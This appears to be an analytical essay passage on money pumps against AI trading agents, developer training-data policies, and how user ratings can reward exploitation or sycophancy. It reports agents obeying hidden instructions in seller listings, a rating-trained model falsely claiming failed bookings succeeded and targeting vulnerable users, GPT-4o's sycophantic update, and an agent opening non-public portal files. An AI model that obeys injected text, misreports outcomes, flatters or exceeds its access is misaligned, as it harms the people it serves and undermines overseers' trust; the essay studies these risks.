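The assistants usually accepted the first proposal they received, choosing it between 60 and 100% of the time across models, and almost never chose the third. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The effect was weakest for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although the GPT-4.1 figures give a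 ratio of 4.5.

If the agent would pick whichever of X and Y arrives first, no fixed ranking of offers can produce its choices. Buyers who dislike waiting may sensibly take the first acceptable offer, but the formula included no penalty for waiting, and the assistants' instructions were to find the lowest price. The bias is therefore a real inconsistency, but it leads to missed bargains rather than sure losses. A customer whose assistant pays $12 for a suitable meal before a $9 offer arrives has spent $3 more than necessary, but is still better off than before the purchase. A money pump would also need someone to buy the meal back, and this market had no resale.

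When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Extra options can't hurt a chooser that can freely ignore them, so the losses came from how the agents chose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results talked to more unsuitable businesses, filled their context with irrelevant material, and accepted poor early proposals. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

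Some sellers falsely claimed a Michelin listing, invented reviews, spread false scares about rivals, or hid fake instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the seller that had hidden the instructions. These losses again come from false information. The simulation had no operator to make repairs afterwards, and its agents did not learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions.

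Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and participants carried out the deals from only one. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

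People with Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices. Among 161 items that sold in more than one version, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. This looks like weak bargaining. A seller that always settles for $38 may have consistent preferences but a poor sense of what the buyer would pay.

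The bicycle suggests how a firm could become exploitable even when none of its agents is. Suppose one of the firm's agents sells bicycles for $38 and another buys them for $65. A trader could buy from the first, sell to the second, and make $27 each time, even though each agent's price stays the same. In the experiment, the two sales happened in separate versions of the market, so nobody could do this.

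Participants hardly noticed that the weaker model, Haiku, had cost them money. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Eleven of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic describes no later change to the agents, since this was a one-week pilot.

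There were therefore no confirmed cases of exploitation in the strict sense across the three trials. Claudius's return to discounts and the assistants' preference for first offers come closest. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because the trials gave them little opportunity to occur. Claudius's customers didn't sell goods back to it, and the restaurant customers' agents only bought. Agents in the employees' market could both buy and sell, but they traded for only a week and nobody tried to lead them through a losing cycle of trades.

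### Cycles that nobody traded on

Direct tests of consistency use questions instead of markets. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios at a time, answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). Buchanan and Foster mention the risk of money pumps but did not try one on the models.

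Eleven of the models chose transitively on at least 95.7% of chains of three portfolios, and four of them always did. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker bargainer in the employees' market, chose transitively on 85.7% of chains, and its choices formed a cycle on the rest. That figure may be noisy, because Buchanan and Foster estimated the choices of commercial models from repeated samples and limited some of the larger tests to save money.

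The larger model did at least as well as the smaller one in the Llama, Qwen, Claude and GPT-4o families. The exception was Google's Gemma, where a newer model with 31 billion weights scored 0.968 and an older one with 9 billion scored 0.986. This mostly fits the prediction that more capable models are more coherent, though the gaps are small except in the Claude family. The test did not include models that reason before they answer, and a shopping agent would normally do some reasoning.

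The transitivity scores average over both orders of presentation, which removes any bias toward a particular position on the list. A trader could exploit that bias by always listing the offer where the model is most likely to take it. Buchanan and Foster say the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when two portfolios are identical. Elsewhere they say it arises among "nearly identical options". If so, it would matter a good deal, since an item and the same item minus a small fee are nearly identical.

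The models did much worse when the menu included a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to both of the others. Such a decoy should not affect how a model compares the original two, but it shifted their relative odds in every model. This shift could support a money pump that trades only two portfolios. Suppose the agent values A above B by d₁ without the decoy, and B above A by d₂ with it. A trader can show the decoy, charge up to d₂ to exchange A for B, remove the decoy, and charge up to d₁ to change back. Each round costs the agent up to d₁ + d₂, which is the size of the shift that the decoy caused. The trader tells no lies and hides nothing about the portfolios, so this would be exploitation in the strict sense.

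Buchanan and Foster score each model's resistance to decoys as 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change a decoy causes in the log odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. A score of 1 means the decoy had no effect. Gemma 4 scored worst, at 0.122, so its |D| is about 2.7. They estimate how strongly its choices respond to returns at 1.482 per percentage point, so the shift is worth about 1.8 points of expected return. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored best, at 0.920, but it responds so weakly to returns that its shift is worth about 4 points. These conversions are rough because they treat an average score as if it came from one typical menu. They still suggest that a model with a better consistency score could lose more per round. The pump would work only on pairs so close in value that the decoy reverses the choice.

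Portfolios can be compared on two numbers, but many choices have no such scale. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should kill. They also asked two factual questions, about city populations and isotope half-lives. Each set had 50 items, and they asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

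In nearly all combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found that random error around a single ranking, the usual explanation for such results, could not account for the pattern. The models' choices remained significantly inconsistent even within a single wording and order. Their measure also detects inconsistencies that are not cycles. If a model chooses A over B nine times in ten, and B over C nine times in ten, a single noisy ranking implies that it chooses A over C at least nine times in ten. A model that does so only six times in ten breaks this rule, but its usual choices do not form a cycle. In the two factual tasks, inconsistency reflects factual errors rather than preferences.

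Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it held several rankings, each consistent, and used one of them for each answer. Their method inferred one ranking for Gemma 4 and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, though it was less reliable with five. If they are right, how vulnerable a model is to a money pump depends on how long it keeps to one ranking. Suppose a model has three equally likely rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) and starts with C. A trader offers it B for C, A for B, and C for A, each for a small fee. If the model draws a new ranking for every offer, it accepts each one two times in three, and the trader needs four and a half offers on average to complete a round. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it accepts at most two trades and then stops. A trader could still exploit it by making the offers in separate conversations.

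The language of a request can also change how much money a model demands. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much six models would accept for an inconvenience to their user, with offers from 10 cents to 1,000 euros. Switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, in some cases up to a hundredfold. A trader might pay an agent a few euros in English to accept a delay, then charge it far more in another language to cancel the delay. This works only if the switch also raises what the model would pay to avoid an inconvenience, and a test of accepted payments can't show whether it does.

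### What would settle the question

Researchers could test this directly by offering an agent money pumps. They would give it a budget, some ordinary business to do, and goods it can both buy and sell, then mix in sequences of offers designed from its earlier choices. The trader would make no false statements, so any sure loss would come from exploitation rather than deception. Running the same sequence within one conversation and across several, with and without a record of past trades, would show how much memory protects the agent. To test beliefs, researchers could try a Dutch book by asking a forecasting agent in separate conversations for its price on an event and on the event not happening, and betting against it if the two prices conflict. Repeating the experiments on successive models from one developer would test whether coherence grows with capability.

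Experiments show only that a loss is possible. Finding out whether it happens in practice requires searching the records of agents that trade with real money. Each record would need to include what the agent gave and received, when, and what it knew at the time. An investigator could treat each good as a point and each accepted trade as an arrow between two points, labelled with the exchange rate. The rates around a losing loop multiply to less than 1, so their logarithms sum to a negative number, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find such loops quickly even among millions of trades. In a shop like Claudius's, comparing each refund with the price originally paid would reveal the simplest case, in which a customer buys an item at a discount and returns it for the full price.

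Many of the loops will happen for reasons other than inconsistent preferences, such as market prices moving, users changing their minds, or sellers lying. To exclude these cases, the investigator would have to check what had changed between the first trade and the last. Only the remaining loops would count as exploitation.

Finding no loops would be informative only if the agents had enough chances to complete one. If an agent could have completed a loop on n occasions and never did, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would therefore take 300 such occasions, and ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take 300,000. Ordinary purchases don't count towards n, because they give the agent no chance to complete a loop. Only the firms that run trading agents are likely to have records on that scale, and their contracts may stop a model's developer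 from reading them.

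## Which records of these losses may be used for training

Contracts and privacy settings prevent developers from training on many of these records. Anthropic and OpenAI may train on most consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on what business customers send them. Firms that use agents to buy supplies or negotiate contracts are usually business customers, so the records of the most expensive exploitation are likely to be the ones developers have the least right to train on.

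### Conversations on consumer accounts

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's conversations with Claude only if the user had opted in. It then switched to an opt-out model, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from those accounts. It excludes the business, government and education versions and all use through the API, which lets a firm's own software call the model. New users choose a setting when they sign up, and existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose one if they wanted to keep using Claude.

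Under wording that took effect on July 8, 2026, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic may train on users' inputs and outputs "unless you opt out through your account settings". ConductAtlas (2026) detected a further revision on September 12, which added 11 sentences and modified two. In late 2026, Anthropic's policy for people who don't use its services still listed three kinds of user conversation as training sources: those that users submit as feedback, those that break its usage rules, and those of users who have opted in. "Opted in" suggests that users must act before training starts, whereas under the July wording they must act to prevent it.

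If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the conversation in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If the user declines, the period is normally 30 days. If a user later opts out, Anthropic stops using their old and new conversations in future training, but the old ones remain in models already trained and in training runs under way. Deleting a conversation also keeps it out of future training, and Anthropic doesn't train on incognito conversations.

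According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*, data sharing is similarly on by default for personal accounts on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. Opting out protects only new conversations.

Other large developers also train on consumer chats. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* summarises a study in which Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King and her colleagues examined the privacy policies of leading American developers. They found that six companies feed users' inputs back into their models, and that only some of them let consumers opt out. They also criticised long storage periods, training on children's data and a lack of transparency. Because the study examined policies, it shows what companies may do with conversations, but not how many they select for training or what they do with a record of a bad purchase.

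When a consumer's shopping agent loses money, permission to train on the record is therefore rarely the obstacle, but the record may be incomplete. In late 2025, according to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company's training data included data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's browser, but excluded raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive. An agent that received a trader's offers through a connector could leave a record of its purchases without the offers that led to them. It is less clear whether raw connector content is still excluded, because under the July 2026 policy anything Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's inputs, and Anthropic may train on inputs.

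Privacy protection can also hide a money pump. Anthropic separates conversations from the user's ID before using them, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* If a round trip's trades are spread over several conversations, an engineer would then find it hard to tell that one person paid for every trade.

### Ratings and safety flags

Anthropic can still train on some conversations after a user has opted out. One exception covers conversations that the user has reported, for example by pressing the thumbs-down button. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI has the same exception, which also covers the entire conversation according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

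A user's rating can allow training on a record that would otherwise be off limits, but only if the user notices that something went wrong. In Anthropic's employee market, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but still rated their deals as fair. Even attentive users rate one conversation at a time, and Anthropic says it doesn't combine feedback with their other conversations.

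Anthropic's other exception covers conversations flagged for safety review. It may use these to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its usage policy and advance safety research. Its examples include training models for its Safeguards team, which handles misuse. It keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its automated classifiers for up to seven.

Records flagged for misuse are a poor source of training data on exploitation in the strict sense. A trader who makes three truthful offers to an agent with cyclic preferences may break no rule at all, leaving nothing for a misuse detector to flag. The detector is more likely to flag a seller who uses a forged invoice, but that record might be used only to improve the detection of forged invoices, leaving the shopping agent's weights unchanged.

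### Business and API traffic

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content includes what the customer and its users submit, as well as the model's replies. If a shop runs its sales agent on Claude and a visitor exploits that agent for money, the visitor's messages are also part of the shop's Customer Content. The terms also classify Customer Content as the customer's confidential information.

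There are two main exceptions. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on conversations that business users report through the feedback button, though the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the button. Customers can also agree to share data. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme through which organisations let the company train on their Claude Code sessions. Neither exception suits a purchasing agent that runs unattended through the API, with no person reading its replies and no feedback button.

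OpenAI's *Your data* states that OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 1, 2023 unless the customer opts in. Its business versions of ChatGPT follow the same default. Organisations can choose to share feedback, test results, fine-tuning data or API traffic, which OpenAI says it uses to identify patterns of use, measure quality and inform later training.

| Type of record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
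|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations | May train on them unless the user opts out. Keeps them up to five years if the user allows training, normally 30 days if not | May train on them unless the user opts out, which affects new conversations only |
| Conversations that a consumer rates | May train on them even after an opt-out. Keeps them for five years | May train on the whole conversation even after an opt-out |
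| Records for safety monitoring | May use flagged consumer conversations after an opt-out, mainly for safety work. Keeps them up to two years | Keeps API traffic for up to 30 days, partly to detect abuse |
| Business and API traffic | No training by default, except on reported conversations and data from customers who opt in. Normally deletes API traffic within 30 days | No training by default, but customers can opt in. Normally deletes API traffic after 30 days |

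The 30-day limits matter as much as the ban on training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal storage period for API inputs and outputs, and ConductAtlas' *API Data Retention and Zero Data Retention Option* quotes a similar clause from OpenAI. If an agent drifts between suppliers for a year before returning to its original contract, the developer would normally have deleted its records of the first 11 months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI learned of it only in August, more than 30 days later.

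Some developers never hold the records. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic doesn't normally get access to what customers send or receive when they use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. OpenAI offers some API customers zero data retention, which means it keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, while some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, as is also true of a money pump.

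Anthropic has tightened its storage rules for its strongest models for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires records from models such as Claude Fable 5.2 to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them, because some misuse shows up only over many requests. Some eligible customers can get a temporary exemption. The longer storage period helps automated systems find harmful content, but those systems aren't meant to detect customers who got a bad deal, and the ban on training still applies.

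### Repairs that stay with the customer

The firm that lost the money has the best evidence, because it holds the contracts, payments and dates and knows whether it meant to go back to the first supplier. It can tell its agent never to return to an earlier contract without approval, or add a program that compares each new offer with past ones. Either fix could work the same day, without changing the model.

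The firm may also be able to train its own copy. Anthropic's terms provide for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and treat the firm's data as Customer Content. The firm may use this service only for itself, and a separate clause forbids customers to use Claude to train competing models. OpenAI's customers also get fine-tuned models for their "use alone", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, and OpenAI doesn't serve those models to anyone else. The correction therefore protects only that firm, and other customers still use the original model.

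Whether a firm finds an inconsistency worth correcting depends on how the losses are spread. The three-dollar pump that ran 200,000 times cost $600,000, more than enough to justify a month of an engineer's work. If the same exploits were spread evenly over 1,000 firms, each would lose $600. None of them would pay for the engineer, and most might not notice the loss. The developer could correct the fault once for all of them, but it can't know the total unless enough firms report their losses.

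The developer also owes the firms little. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude liability for lost profits and, apart from its duty to defend customers against certain legal claims, cap what it owes at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also make the customer responsible for checking whether the model's output suits the purpose. Anthropic has commercial reasons to fix a fault that drives customers away, but little reason to fix one that costs each customer $600 without being noticed.

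The barrier is lower where the company that trains a model also sells the product that uses it. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, trains on traffic from its own product. Anthropic's office shop and employee market are similar, because Anthropic ran the trials itself and lists internally generated data among its training sources. The published losses from AI agents' trading are therefore among the easiest for a developer to use for training, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a loss inside a customer's purchasing department.

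### A thousand exploited episodes

This example uses invented counts and pass rates to show how these rules combine with the other links between a loss and a lasting correction. Suppose traders exploit AI agents 1,000 times, 900 through business or API access and 100 on consumer accounts. The loss has occurred in every case, so five links remain.

| Link | Share that passes | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|
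| Some system records the whole sequence of trades | 50% | 500 |
| Someone recognises the loss | 20% | 100 |
| The developer may train on the record | 10% | 10 |
| The record becomes a penalty in training | 50% | 5 |
| The correction survives into a released model | 80% | 4 |

The 10% permission figure combines two very different rates. Of the 100 recognised losses, 90 come from business or API access and 10 from consumers. If the developer may use one business record in 30 and seven consumer records in ten, it gets three business records and seven consumer records.

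With these figures, permission limits the number of corrections the most. If the other links stayed the same, full permission would raise the final number from 4 to 40. Perfect recognition would raise it to 20, and either perfect recording or turning every usable record into a penalty would raise it to 8. Recording removes the most episodes, 500, only because it comes first. Permission would remove 900 in that position.

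That ranking depends on the guess about recognition. If people recognised only one recorded loss in 20, the recognition rate would be lower than the permission rate, and the expected number of corrections would fall from 4 to 1. No developer has published figures that would show which recognition rate is closer to the truth. The rules on business data are public, so the low rate for permission is better supported than the rate for recognition.

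The usable records are also unrepresentative. In this example, consumers suffer a tenth of the losses but supply seven of the ten usable records. A developer that corrected the problems it saw most often would work on household shopping first, even if more money were being lost on procurement contracts.

The example also assumes that recognising a loss has no effect on whether a customer lets the developer use the record. But a firm that discovers an expensive loop has a motive to share the evidence. If one in three such firms did, the developer would have 30 business records and seven consumer ones, and about 15 corrections would reach a released model instead of four.

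A firm can help the developer without sharing a transcript by describing how the trader ordered the offers. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to use customers' feedback about its services, and its engineers could then write variations of the trap for training. They seem to have less freedom if they find the trap in a customer's logs during a safety review, because the terms restrict the use of confidential information. The restriction doesn't cover information that becomes public, that Anthropic gets from a third party without a breach of confidentiality, or that it develops independently.

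## What user ratings and preference comparisons reward

The invented tally of 1,000 exploited episodes assumed that half of the usable records would become penalties in training, which may be too high. Much of the feedback that developers may use comes from people rating replies in a chat. A customer who has just got a bargain from an agent has good reason to rate it highly, so training on that rating can reward the agent for being exploited.

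### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. It gives each response a score, r, that predicts these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(i chosen over j) = 1/(1 + exp(r_j − r_i)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point more than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points more has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

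Like utilities, these scores cannot form a cycle, but a group's majority preferences can, as the votes of the three company directors did. If raters split this way over three responses, the formula fits best by giving all three the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also show that with three or more raters, under a standard random model of how people rank things, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

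A single rater's choices can form a cycle too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces this to different attributes deciding different comparisons, as when Jay weighed pay against interest in choosing a job. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues for models that predict the result of each comparison directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describe such models, which score pairs of responses instead of single ones. These models represent raters' choices more faithfully, which can work against coherence. If people's choices among three products form a cycle, a method that preserves the cycle creates no training pressure to remove it.

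Ordinary reward models can't represent a cycle, so they push agents toward coherence, but only among responses to the same prompt. They can still reward an agent for choosing in a cycle across prompts. Suppose each of Alex's three trades is offered in its own chat. In the first, raters compare "yes, I'll give you C and a dollar for B" with "no, thanks". In the other two, they compare accepting and refusing a trade from B to A, and then from A to C. If raters prefer the obliging reply each time, the reward model can match their choices by scoring each acceptance a point above its refusal. The six scores are consistent because they belong to replies, not to computers.

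Nothing in the data compares a reply in one chat with a reply in another. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave all its predictions unchanged. Training the language model on these scores doesn't supply the missing comparison either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result of training against a reward as

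new probability of y = (old probability of y) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Adding 10 points to every response multiplies the top and the bottom by the same amount, and the model's behaviour stays as it was.

Two things weaken this conclusion. The same network scores the responses to all prompts, so it may learn to score circular trading lower in general from examples where raters noticed it. If all three offers come in one chat, the third prompt contains the first two trades, so an attentive rater can rate the last acceptance lower.

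### Sold for $5, bought back for $7

Suppose a shop's agent sells a lamp for $5 in one chat and buys the same lamp back for $7 in another. Both replies are quick and friendly, and both get a thumbs-up. The shop has the lamp it started with and $2 less, but neither rating reflects the loss.

Separate ratings could have recorded it. Let v be what the lamp is worth to the shop. Selling it for $5 changes the shop's position by 5 − v, and buying it for $7 changes it by v − 7. The sum is

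(5 − v) + (v − 7) = −2,

whatever v is. Anyone who scored both trades against the same value would have to mark down at least one of them, and the two marks would add up to the full loss. At a value of $6, each trade loses a dollar. The ratings miss the loss because the customers don't use a common value for the lamp, or any value to the shop at all. They judge whether the agent was helpful to them.

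The two customers may also be the same person, who has gained $2 and given the agent two positive ratings. When two sides bargain only over price, every dollar the agent loses goes to the other side. If customers give better ratings when they get better deals, the agent's ratings rise with its losses. Training on those ratings would then make both the cheap sale and the expensive purchase more likely. The customers of Anthropic's office shop, who talked its agent into discount codes and a free tungsten cube, would probably have rated those conversations well.

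Shapira and colleagues' analysis gives a way to estimate how quickly this could happen. They developed it for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but the result holds for any behaviour that can be flagged in a single reply. When training pushes gently, the probability p of the behaviour changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × G,

where G is the average score of replies that show the behaviour minus the average score of those that don't. Suppose the agent agrees to each of the lamp trades half the time, customers' ratings put agreement 0.4 points above refusal, and β is 1. Each probability then rises by about 0.1, to 0.6. A trader who tries both trades would complete the round trip 36% of the time, up from 25%, and the average loss per attempt would rise from 50 to 72 cents. If the agent had agreed only 1% of the time, the same ratings would have raised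 that by less than half a percentage point. Biased ratings therefore do most damage where the model was already wavering, which is also where its choices are most likely to be inconsistent.

Under the usual contracts, Anthropic or OpenAI could not train on the lamp chats, because they belong to the shop. The shop could still pay to fine-tune its own copy of the model on its customers' ratings, but this would make its agent easier to exploit. The incentives are better when the agent works for the person who rates it. A consumer whose shopping agent buys a lamp for $7 and sells it for $5 loses their own money, and will presumably press thumbs-down if they notice. But they may not notice if they see only a polite confirmation of each trade.

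Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the model could see but the user could not. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming that bookings had succeeded, asking users whether they really wanted to travel, or carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong.

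In another task, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when those users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to give it to them and behave properly with everyone else. A shop's agent might similarly learn to hold its prices with most customers but give in to the few whose ratings reward it. That would be hard to find by testing the agent on typical customers. But language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers call some of the scenarios unrealistic.

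### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings changing a widely used model involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail an update that the company withdrew within days.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each, it trained the model further on examples of ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning with a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety, and whether users liked the answer. The relative weight of each reward shaped how the model behaved.

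OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

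OpenAI then reviewed the new model before release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

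The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

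The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem. Their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn better ratings, then took good ratings as evidence that the training had worked. A shop would make the same mistake if it fine-tuned its agent on customers' ratings and checked the result with a customer survey. The survey results would improve as the agent's prices became worse for the shop.

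In a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison expressed surprise that this appeared to be the first time the company had used the ratings in this way, since it had been collecting them for years. Yet OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models. OpenAI reports that it made several changes together, and it reports no experiment that separates their effects. The case is good evidence that ratings can push a model toward agreement, but it doesn't show how much of the change they caused.

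The episode is not evidence about preference coherence, because OpenAI did not report offering the model any trades or testing its choices for cycles, and a wish to please can be consistent, as with Claudius's giveaways. Training a model to be more agreeable could still indirectly produce more round trips, since a model that agrees with whoever is talking to it may accept a buyer's claim that a lamp is worth only $5 and, later, a seller's claim that it is worth $7. Nobody has published a test of this using the withdrawn model.

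OpenAI also removed the fault by restoring the old weights, not by further training. It could do this quickly because a great many people saw the new behaviour at once, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A shop agent that loses $2 on an occasional lamp would not attract as much attention.

### What users praise and what they miss

A larger set of ratings suggests that people mark down the harms they notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations.

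The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance by sending a message that they later felt wasn't really theirs, gave good ratings much less often than usual. Users who had come to believe something false gave good ratings more often than usual, presumably because they still believed it. Exploited users would probably divide in the same way, with those who notice a round trip complaining and the rest thanking the agent for its help. Sharma and colleagues caution that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that they couldn't know how the same users would have rated a different response.

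They also checked whether a reward model would correct the bias. For each of 360 test prompts, they generated 32 responses and scored them with an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Selecting the responses it scored highest did not change the rate of harmful responses much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but this stage of training would still have left the problem about as bad as before.

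Ratings are scarce, so researchers have also looked for feedback in what users type next, such as "that's wrong" or "thanks, perfect". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chats, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. Users often gave feedback, most of it negative, and in longer conversations it made up more than half of their later messages. In LMSYS, praise tended to follow poor prompts, and many of the users giving it were encouraging the model for complying with harmful requests. An exploiter has the same motive to praise an agent that has just accepted a bad trade.

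Liu, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o-mini to label each user message after the first in a conversation as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and it was right 55% of the time. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate responses that had pleased users and avoid those that hadn't. Vicuna scored about the same as before on a set of short questions. On a harder set drawn from real use, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one collection of conversations and to 24.3 after training on the other. Mistral mostly improved.

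Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame such disappointing results partly on how researchers measure improvement. They had a larger and a smaller model revise their responses with and without the user's comment. On problems from real conversations, the larger model fixed 70% without the comment and 89% with it, and the smaller one went from 26% to 53%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to pick the better of the two revisions. It chose the corrected one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, apparently because it was swayed by style.

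These figures need some caution. An automated grader decided whether a problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Its kappa was much higher, 0.81, on problems the researchers had planted. The researchers also tested revisions rather than training, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

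The planted problems show how much information a bare rating loses. When the comment explained how to fix the error, the larger model fixed 9 percentage points more of them and the smaller model 32 points more. When the comment only indicated that something was wrong, about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, the gains were 3 and 10 points. In the lamp example, a shopkeeper who wrote "you sold this for $5 yesterday" would give the developer a usable correction. A thumbs-down on the purchase might mean the price was too high, the lamp was ugly or the agent was rude.

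Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about 48% of the comments from real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest reflected one person's tastes. Whether a price is good also depends on the buyer. Paying $7 for a lamp is a mistake for a shop that has just sold one for $5, but it may be a good purchase for a collector. Training a model on "don't pay $7 for a lamp" would teach it the wrong lesson, because the shop's mistake was paying more for a lamp than it had just sold one for.

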